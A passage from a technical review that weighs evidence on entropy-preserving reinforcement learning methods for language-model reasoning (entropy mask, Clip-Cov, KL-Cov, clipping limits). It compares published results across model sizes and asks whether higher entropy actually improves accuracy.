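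Another experiment tested the theory with a real optimizer, AdamW. After one update of Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers copied the model and the optimizer's state, then applied a second update to each copy, changing only which clipping limits were on. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Jin and colleagues had suspected that AdamW weakened the covariance theory's predictions, but entropy still moved in the predicted directions here. This test is cleaner than the covariance test because it compares copies of the same model rather than noisy changes between training steps.

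Separate runs by Jin and colleagues also match the theory. When they tightened the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.12, so that it blocked more penalties, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.047. When they instead loosened it to 0.28, entropy fell slightly to 0.016.

### Clipping compared with Clip-Cov

The theory explains what Clip-Cov removes. The lower clipping limit blocks the penalty on an unlikely token in a wrong answer only after the token's probability has fallen by 20% during the round. Clip-Cov can remove the token from the first update, because the score it uses to select tokens doesn't depend on how far their probabilities have moved. It therefore acts like an earlier lower limit for a few of the tokens whose penalties reduce entropy.

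The paper on clipping does not analyse Clip-Cov, so this connection depends on the arithmetic of the covariance score. If the connection is right, the choice of tokens matters only in that a method must block penalties on unlikely tokens or stop blocking rewards for them. It can do either without calculating a covariance score.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports results with true rewards that show how much clipping limits alone can achieve. The results come from three runs per setting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores are averaged over four mathematics tests, and the values after ± are standard deviations between runs.

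| Clipping | pass@32 (%) | mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by 5 points and left mean accuracy almost unchanged. Clip-Cov showed the same pattern in Jin and colleagues' study, raising pass@64 by 4.6 points. The researchers also tried 15 combinations of limits on a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 on GSM8K but had no clear relationship with mean@32.

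The two gains are not directly comparable because the models, number of samples and training set-ups differ. In Jin and colleagues' runs, clip-higher reached a pass@64 of 73.8% and removing both limits reached 72.0%, compared with 75.8% for Clip-Cov. Adjusting the limits can therefore produce the same kind of gain, but it is unclear whether it can produce as large a gain as Clip-Cov.

### Random masks and the 20% rule

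For the entropy mask, the corresponding control is to train on a random 20% of tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* includes this control on Qwen3-8B-Base. The paper mainly divides tokens by attention entropy (how widely the model spreads its attention), which had a correlation of only −0.19 with token entropy over nearly 98,000 tokens. But one comparison selects the top 20% by token entropy, so it tests the rule directly.

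The researchers trained with DAPO and repeated the runs. The table gives the scores in percent, with the spread between runs for the average.

| Tokens used in training | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 34.2 | 25.7 | 71.8 | 34.4 ± 0.5 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 32.8 | 22.9 | 70.9 | 33.7 ± 0.7 |
| Top 20% by token entropy | 1.8 | 33.7 | 27.5 | 74.4 | 34.4 ± 1.1 |
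| Bottom 20% by attention entropy | 5.6 | 30.5 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 31.7 ± 0.4 |
| Top 20% by attention entropy | 4.6 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 46.8 | 22.1 ± 10.6 |

Models trained on high-entropy tokens scored 0.7 points higher on average than models trained on randomly selected tokens, which is within the spread between runs. The difference was larger on some tests. Selecting high-entropy tokens gave better scores on Minerva and MATH, but a score 6.3 points lower than random selection on AIME, where Wang and colleagues found their largest gains.

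Random selection does well for a statistical reason. If each token has the same probability q of staying in the update, the average gradient of the selected tokens approximates that of all the tokens. In the paper's derivation, the error is about

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\mathrm{random}}-g_{\mathrm{full}}\|^2\approx\frac{1-q}{qT}\,\overline{V}$$

where T is the number of tokens and V̄ is the average squared length of a single token's gradient. With q = 0.2, the error is 4V̄/T, which becomes small when T is large. Measurements during training agreed, since the gradient from random tokens stayed closer to the full gradient than those from tokens chosen by attention entropy.

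Training on only the 20% of tokens kept by the entropy mask without losing accuracy does not show that those tokens are special, since a random 20% can do nearly as well. Only a gain over training on all tokens needs a further explanation, because a random subset should not produce a gain merely by approximating the full gradient. Wang and colleagues found such gains at 14B and 32B, but the random-selection control used an 8B model, where their gain was only half a point.

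The set-ups also differ in ways that could affect the comparison. This study ranks tokens within each response instead of across the batch, and it normally divides the loss by the number of selected tokens, which gives each one about five times the weight it has in the original method. Its model trained on all tokens scored 5.8% on AIME, while Wang and colleagues' 8B baseline scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 25.4% on AIME 2025. It also used different training problems, a limit of 8,192 tokens per response and strict string matching to check answers.

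Some rules for choosing tokens do much worse than random selection, though this does not mean that any rule does much better. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest token entropy left the model near the bottom on most measures, and its responses shrank to almost nothing. Training on only the first fifth of each response almost completely failed, and training on only the last fifth did better but still fell well short of full training. Five of the eight runs that used the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed.

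FRACT's controls give stronger evidence that the choice of tokens matters, because the same total penalty helped little when applied to random tokens. The choice may matter more for penalties than for masks, since a penalty changes the average direction of training while a random mask leaves it roughly unchanged.

### Where the two selection rules conflict

The entropy mask can keep a token that Clip-Cov removes. Suppose the model must choose between four tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The entropy is 1.14, well above the threshold of 0.672 that Wang and colleagues measured, so the mask would keep this position in the update. If the model draws the 5% token and the answer is wrong, with an advantage of −1, the token's covariance score is about 2.6, using the average log-probability of −0.4 assumed earlier. This score is within Clip-Cov's range of 1 to 5, so Clip-Cov may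 remove the token.

| Token drawn | Answer | Token entropy | Covariance score | Entropy mask | Clip-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% token, with alternatives at 50%, 30% and 15% | wrong | 1.14 | 2.6 | keeps | may remove |
| The same 5% token | right | 1.14 | −2.6 | keeps | keeps |
| 1% token, with one alternative at 99% | wrong | 0.056 | 4.2 | drops | may remove |
| 99% token, with one alternative at 1% | right | 0.056 | 0.39 | drops | keeps |

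In the first row, the mask keeps the token on the reasoning that it is part of an important decision and that the wrong answer is evidence against the model's choice. Clip-Cov is designed to prevent this kind of update because it threatens exploration. By the formula of Wang, Xie and colleagues, penalizing this token lowers entropy by about 0.18 times the step size. Results from He and colleagues support keeping such tokens, since training on high-entropy tokens in wrong answers converged faster than training on low-entropy ones. But they did not separate unlikely sampled tokens from likely ones.

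This conflict involves few tokens. Clip-Cov removes 0.02% of all tokens, so even if all of them were at high-entropy positions, they would make up only 0.1% of the tokens the mask keeps. The methods differ more often on confident tokens like the one in the last row, which the mask drops in large numbers and Clip-Cov almost always keeps.

The two rules can therefore work together, with Clip-Cov removing a few of the tokens the mask keeps. A direct test of the conflict would apply the entropy mask in two runs. One run would also remove unlikely tokens in wrong answers, and the other would remove the same number of random high-entropy tokens from wrong answers. If both runs ended with the same entropy and accuracy, the covariance score would add nothing to the mask.

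## Does preserving entropy raise final accuracy?

The entropy mask, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov all kept token entropy higher than ordinary training did, and their inventors attribute at least part of the accuracy gains to this. They reason that a model with more varied responses keeps finding new solutions to learn from. Cui and colleagues gave a formula relating entropy to accuracy, which partly motivated Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

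### A formula for accuracy in terms of entropy

The formula is

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where R is accuracy on the test problems, H is average token entropy on the training problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Since e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between, accuracy rises in a straight line as this number falls towards 1. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues regard as the model's ceiling.

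Suppose a model starts with an entropy of 0.5 and an accuracy of 20%, and its ceiling is 50%. Then a is about 0.46 and b about 0.96. By the time entropy has fallen to 0.1, accuracy is 45%, so only 5 points are left to gain.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the runs described earlier, on 11 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. The two constants, a and b, were enough to fit more than 200 measurements. On Qwen2.5-7B, three reinforcement learning algorithms followed the same curve, although they estimate advantages differently. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a and b changed steadily with the logarithm of model size, so Cui and colleagues suggest using small models to predict how well a larger one will do.

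They also fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used the formula to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. At the final step, it was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. The formula calculates accuracy from entropy, not time, so a and b alone predict only the accuracy ceiling. Predicting accuracy at a particular later step also requires the entropy at that step.

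Taken literally, the formula implies that preserving entropy limits accuracy, because accuracy on the curve is highest when entropy is zero. In the example above, a run that held entropy at 0.2 would stay about 10 points below the ceiling. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov can therefore raise final accuracy only if they move the model onto a different curve.

Cui and colleagues fitted their formula to runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, so the fit cannot show whether preserving entropy raises final accuracy. In their 32B experiment, KL-Cov kept entropy far higher than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, so the ceiling is evidently not fixed by the model and data alone. But when they used their methods to set entropy at different levels, they found no relationship between the level and accuracy. They also acknowledge that the formula may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy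 patterns.

### Entropy can fall because accuracy rises

The formula leaves open whether lower entropy leads to higher accuracy or the reverse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* splits average token entropy by whether the response was right:

$$H = p\,H_{\mathrm{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\mathrm{wrong}}$$

Here p is the share of responses that are right. Token entropy was higher in wrong responses in all 12 cases the study compared. Average entropy therefore falls as the model gets more answers right, even if the entropy of right responses and the entropy of wrong responses both stay the same. If entropy is 0.3 in right responses and 0.5 in wrong ones, raising p from 20% to 60% lowers the average from 0.46 to 0.38.

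In this example, accuracy affects entropy rather than the reverse, but plotting one against the other would still give a straight line, close to Cui and colleagues' curve when entropy is low. This effect can explain only part of the decline in entropy, because average entropy cannot fall below the entropy of correct responses unless their entropy falls too, and in Cui and colleagues' runs entropy came close to zero.

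The split also shows why higher average entropy is not necessarily useful. A method could keep entropy high by preserving several good ways to solve a problem, or by leaving the model uncertain in responses that fail anyway.

### Six training methods on two models

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two newer GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. EP-GRPO adjusts each token's advantage according to the token's entropy, while GTPO is meant to stop entropy from growing when training penalizes confident responses. Each method had one run per model, which made one pass through the same 8,000 problems with eight responses per problem. All runs used LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for training by freezing the model's weights and training small matrices added to them.

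Methods that preserved more entropy did not tend to score higher. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training but still scored 61.0% on MATH500 at 3B and 71.0% at 7B, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy over five tests but finished with one of the lowest entropies. Its lead therefore cannot come from having more entropy at the end of training, which is what the method was designed to achieve. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but scored below GRPO.

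A few answers can noticeably change the average accuracy, though. The five tests count equally, but four of them have only 30 or 40 problems, judging by the increments in their scores. One more correct answer on an AIME exam raises the average by 0.67 points, while one more on MATH500 raises it by 0.04. The table also lists the total number of problems each model solved, calculated from its scores.

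| Training | 3B average (%) | 3B solved, of 640 | 7B average (%) | 7B solved, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.05 | 268 | 19.53 | 203 |
| GRPO | 24.43 | 342 | 31.69 | 392 |
| DAPO | 24.38 | 344 | 33.44 | 420 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.75 | 355 | 28.56 | 391 |
| KL-Cov | 23.35 | 334 | 35.72 | 384 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.78 | 328 | 30.97 | 396 |
| GTPO | 24.03 | 328 | 31.37 | 387 |

At 7B, KL-Cov had the highest average but solved the fewest problems of any trained model. Compared with GRPO, it solved eight more problems on the four small tests and 16 fewer on MATH500. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest average and solved the most problems, 13 more than GRPO. A second run of each method could easily change these rankings. The study is evidence against a strong link between entropy and accuracy, but noise could hide a modest one.

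The covariance lemma predicted changes in entropy much more reliably, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. But it has no term for accuracy, so even if it describes entropy collapse correctly, it doesn't imply that preventing the collapse will improve accuracy.

### The breakdown of Clip-Cov at 7B

The Clip-Cov run at 7B broke down after step 3,600, and its accuracy on MATH500 stayed near zero. The researchers suggest that the model did not recover because GRPO and Clip-Cov both get little training signal once nearly every response is wrong. This does not explain why it began to fail. With one run per method, it is also unclear whether Clip-Cov caused the breakdown or only failed to prevent it. Cui and colleagues trained the same 7B model with Clip-Cov and reported higher accuracy than with GRPO, but they used different problems and discarded prompts whose responses were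 all right or all wrong.

The Clip-Cov scores in the table come from step 3,600, before the breakdown. The MATH500 score for that step is 60.8% in the paper's text but 72.8% in its results table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the lower score would reduce Clip-Cov's 7B average from 28.6% to 26.2%, further below GRPO's 31.7%.

### Varied tokens and varied answers

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, but exploration in RLVR depends on whether whole responses differ in useful ways. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each mathematics question and calculated both the average token entropy and the entropy of the final answers. Answer entropy is zero if all 32 responses give the same answer, even if they reach it in different ways.

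Two of the tested models became less certain about tokens but more consistent in their answers. One is a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. The other is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for a long time with several measures to prevent entropy collapse. Each cell gives the value before training, then after.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
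| ProRL, 1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO, 32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

An answer entropy of 1.61 corresponds to choosing evenly among about five answers, and one of 0.61 to fewer than two. The DAPO model thus gave fewer different answers while its choice of words became less predictable. This can happen, for example, when the model phrases its steps differently or uses a different method but reaches the same answer.

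These models also gained accuracy as token entropy rose, whereas in Cui and colleagues' formula accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. A model can therefore become more accurate without losing token entropy. These results do not refute the formula for training that does nothing to maintain entropy, because both recipes took steps to maintain it.

The other three models in this comparison, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, lost both kinds of entropy. Even among these models, lower token entropy did not always mean lower answer entropy. Of two 7B models trained from the same starting point, Skywork-OR1 had lower token entropy than AceReason (0.16 versus 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 versus 0.50).

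When a question has one right answer, a model that always gives it has an answer entropy of zero, so low answer entropy is not a fault in itself. However, a model whose answer entropy falls during training may also lose the ability to solve problems that it used to solve occasionally. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving each model 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. They then listed the questions that a model solved at least once before training but never after, or the reverse.

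The first version of ProRL newly solved 36 of 3,404 questions and no longer solved 163. For the second version, the figures were 48 and 175. Some of these gains and losses will be due to luck, since a sample may miss a rare success, but if luck were the main cause, gains and losses would be about equal. ProRL therefore became unable to solve some problems within the allowed number of attempts, even though its token entropy had increased on the mathematics tests.

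They saw the same kind of loss in a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of OlympiadBench problems it solved fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. Compared with the start of the run, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained five and lost 61 by the end.

### Varied solution methods

Responses can differ in their method of solution as well as in their wording and final answer. For example, a model might factor an equation in some responses and complete the square in others, and reach the same answer both ways. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* took the correct responses with valid reasoning and grouped them by main strategy. It then computed the entropy of the strategies for each problem and converted it into an effective number of strategies, just as e^H converts token entropy H into an effective number of tokens.

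Every trained model that could be assessed used fewer strategies than its base model. The next table gives the share of the effective number of strategies that remained after training, along with pass@64 on MATH500. Clip-Cov at 7B has no pass@64 result, and its strategy figure comes from before the breakdown.

| Training | 3B strategies kept (%) | 3B pass@64 (%) | 7B strategies kept (%) | 7B pass@64 (%) |
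|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 94.2 | 93.0 | 89.6 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 91.1 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0 | 93.2 | 93.5 | not given |
| KL-Cov | 94.8 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 89.6 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both kept more strategies than GRPO at each model size, which supports the claim that they preserve useful variety. Trained models that kept more strategies also tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six models at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B. The researchers call this result exploratory, and with so few models only the 7B correlation is statistically significant. KL-Cov's lead over GRPO in pass@64 is only three problems at 3B and five at 7B.

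Keeping more strategies did not bring higher accuracy in a single attempt. DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO at 7B but scored 5.4 points higher on MATH500. EP-GRPO kept the most strategies at both model sizes but did not have the highest average accuracy at either. Having more strategies seems to help mainly when a model has many attempts. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern on Qwen, where runs with more entropy usually had a higher pass@64 but no better average accuracy.

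### A search agent with controlled entropy

Most evidence on these methods comes from mathematics, where the model writes one long response. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*), Verma (2026) describes using Clip-Cov to train an agent that answers questions by calling a search tool over several turns. The agent was based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

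Verma tried five versions. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, the responses to each question became alike, and learning stalled. The next two added an entropy bonus, but entropy still collapsed when the bonus was too small, and the agent produced noise when it was too large. The fourth used clip-higher, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The fifth combined clip-higher with Clip-Cov, and entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

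As entropy slowly declined between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Verma concludes that entropy should fall in a controlled way rather than stay constant.

The run shows that an agent can keep learning for hundreds of steps while its entropy stays high, but not that high entropy caused the improvement, since another 250 steps of training might have raised accuracy anyway. Entropy was also more than three times its level at the start of the first version, so the run raised entropy rather than just preserving it.

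There is also some doubt about the method. The book's code outline calculates the covariance score from probabilities, while Cui and colleagues use log-probabilities. This makes a large difference for rare tokens, whose log-probabilities can be far below the average. The book is also inconsistent about whether Verma has tested the method on a 14-billion-parameter coding agent, and it gives no settings for that test.

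### Comparisons by other groups

Researchers often compare new methods with the entropy mask, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, which provides independent results for all three. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduced SENT, which trains first on easier problems, those where the model's sampled answers tend to agree. It also applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens and a stronger penalty to those with high covariance scores.

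Their most complete comparison uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on the DAPO mathematics problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests, each with 8, 16 and 32 samples per problem.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.75 | 57.61 |
| GRPO | 34.86 | 61.59 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 40.79 | 65.29 |
| Entropy mask | 42.98 | 65.31 |
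| Clip-Cov | 41.89 | 63.16 |
| KL-Cov | 40.64 | 62.95 |
| SENT | 44.01 | 68.57 |

The mask, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov improved average accuracy over GRPO by 8.1, 7.0 and 5.8 points, which are large gains for such a small model. However, GRPO is a poor baseline here because it lowered the model's accuracy by 2.9 points. Over the untrained model, the gains are 5.2, 4.1 and 2.9 points. The ordinary entropy bonus matched the mask in the share of problems solved at least once.

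The limit on response length may explain why GRPO did so badly. Cao and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens per response in training, although the model had learned from a larger model to reason at greater length. After training with GRPO, its answers to OlympiadBench problems averaged 1,007 tokens, compared with 4,007 after SENT. If a tight limit trains the model to cut its reasoning short, a method that weakens the updates could score better just by changing the model less. Cao and colleagues do not report answer lengths for the mask, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, which would help to test this explanation.

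On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mask alone gave no clear gain over GRPO. Average accuracy over the six tests was 38.8% with the mask and 38.7% with GRPO. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts was 60.4% with the mask and 60.7% with GRPO. At 14B, Cao and colleagues compared SENT only with GRPO, so we cannot tell from their results whether the mask works better on larger models.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, studied what happens when training problems are scarce. With only 32 problems from the subject of interest, entropy fell much lower than with 1,000. Their method, HEAL, adds 384 problems in commonsense reasoning. It also gives an extra reward to responses in which entropy rises and falls as it does in responses to the commonsense problems. They compared it with other methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

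| Training | Medicine (%) | Physics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected problems only | 43.04 | 35.34 | 37.36 |
| Entropy bonus | 42.79 | 34.43 | 38.27 |
| Clip-higher | 42.59 | 34.52 | 39.18 |
| Entropy mask | 42.47 | 36.36 | 40.08 |
| KL-Cov | 44.00 | 35.58 | 38.57 |
| HEAL | 44.67 | 37.20 | 41.28 |

The first row comes from a separate test where Liu and colleagues switched off HEAL's extra reward. It is probably the right baseline for the other methods, since they all used the same training data. If so, the mask gained 1.1 points and KL-Cov 0.8 points, averaged over the three subjects. The mask's gain came mostly from code, and it did slightly worse in medicine.

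HEAL offers some support for preserving entropy. Adding its extra reward to training on randomly chosen commonsense problems raised scores by 1.8 points in medicine, 2.5 in physics and 3.6 in code. The plain entropy bonus eventually made entropy explode and brought almost no gain on average. Raising entropy may therefore help only in the right places, although HEAL's reward also changes which responses the model learns from.

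### Results by model size

The next table collects these comparisons and those from earlier sections, showing the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. The baseline is DAPO for He and colleagues and for *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, and GRPO for the rest. The studies used different tests and numbers of samples, so the size of a change is only roughly comparable between rows.

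| Study | Model size | Entropy mask | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 1.5B | +8.1 | +7.0 | +5.8 |
| He and colleagues | 1.5B | −1.4 | | +1.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | 1.5B | −0.6 | | |
| *Taming Extreme Tokens* | 1.5B | | +1.0 | |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.7B | +1.1 | | +0.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | 3B | −0.6 | | |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | 3B | | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| Cao and colleagues | 7B | +0.1 | | |
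| He and colleagues | 7B | +0.7 | | −0.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | 7B | +0.8 | | |
| *Taming Extreme Tokens* | 7B | | +0.6 | |
| Jin and colleagues | 7B | | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | 7B | | −3.1 | +4.0 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | 8B | 0.0 | | |

The mask's effect ranges from −1.4 to +1.1 points and averages about zero, excluding the 1.5B results of Cao and colleagues, where GRPO had made the model worse. The effects of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov vary more, with gains and losses of several points. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports the largest of these, but a few problems on its small tests can move the average that far.

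Most of these groups were promoting their own method and had little incentive to find the best settings for the mask, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, so the table may understate what these three methods can do. But the groups also wanted their method to beat the baseline, so they had no obvious reason to favour the baseline over the other three.

None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so no comparison in the table repeats the original experiments at 14B or 32B. The largest claimed gains are at 32B. At 8B, Wang and colleagues gained only half a point from the mask, which is consistent with the independent results. Wu and colleagues studied a 32B DAPO model, but it used neither the mask nor a covariance method. The evidence for large models therefore consists of single runs by the groups that invented the methods.
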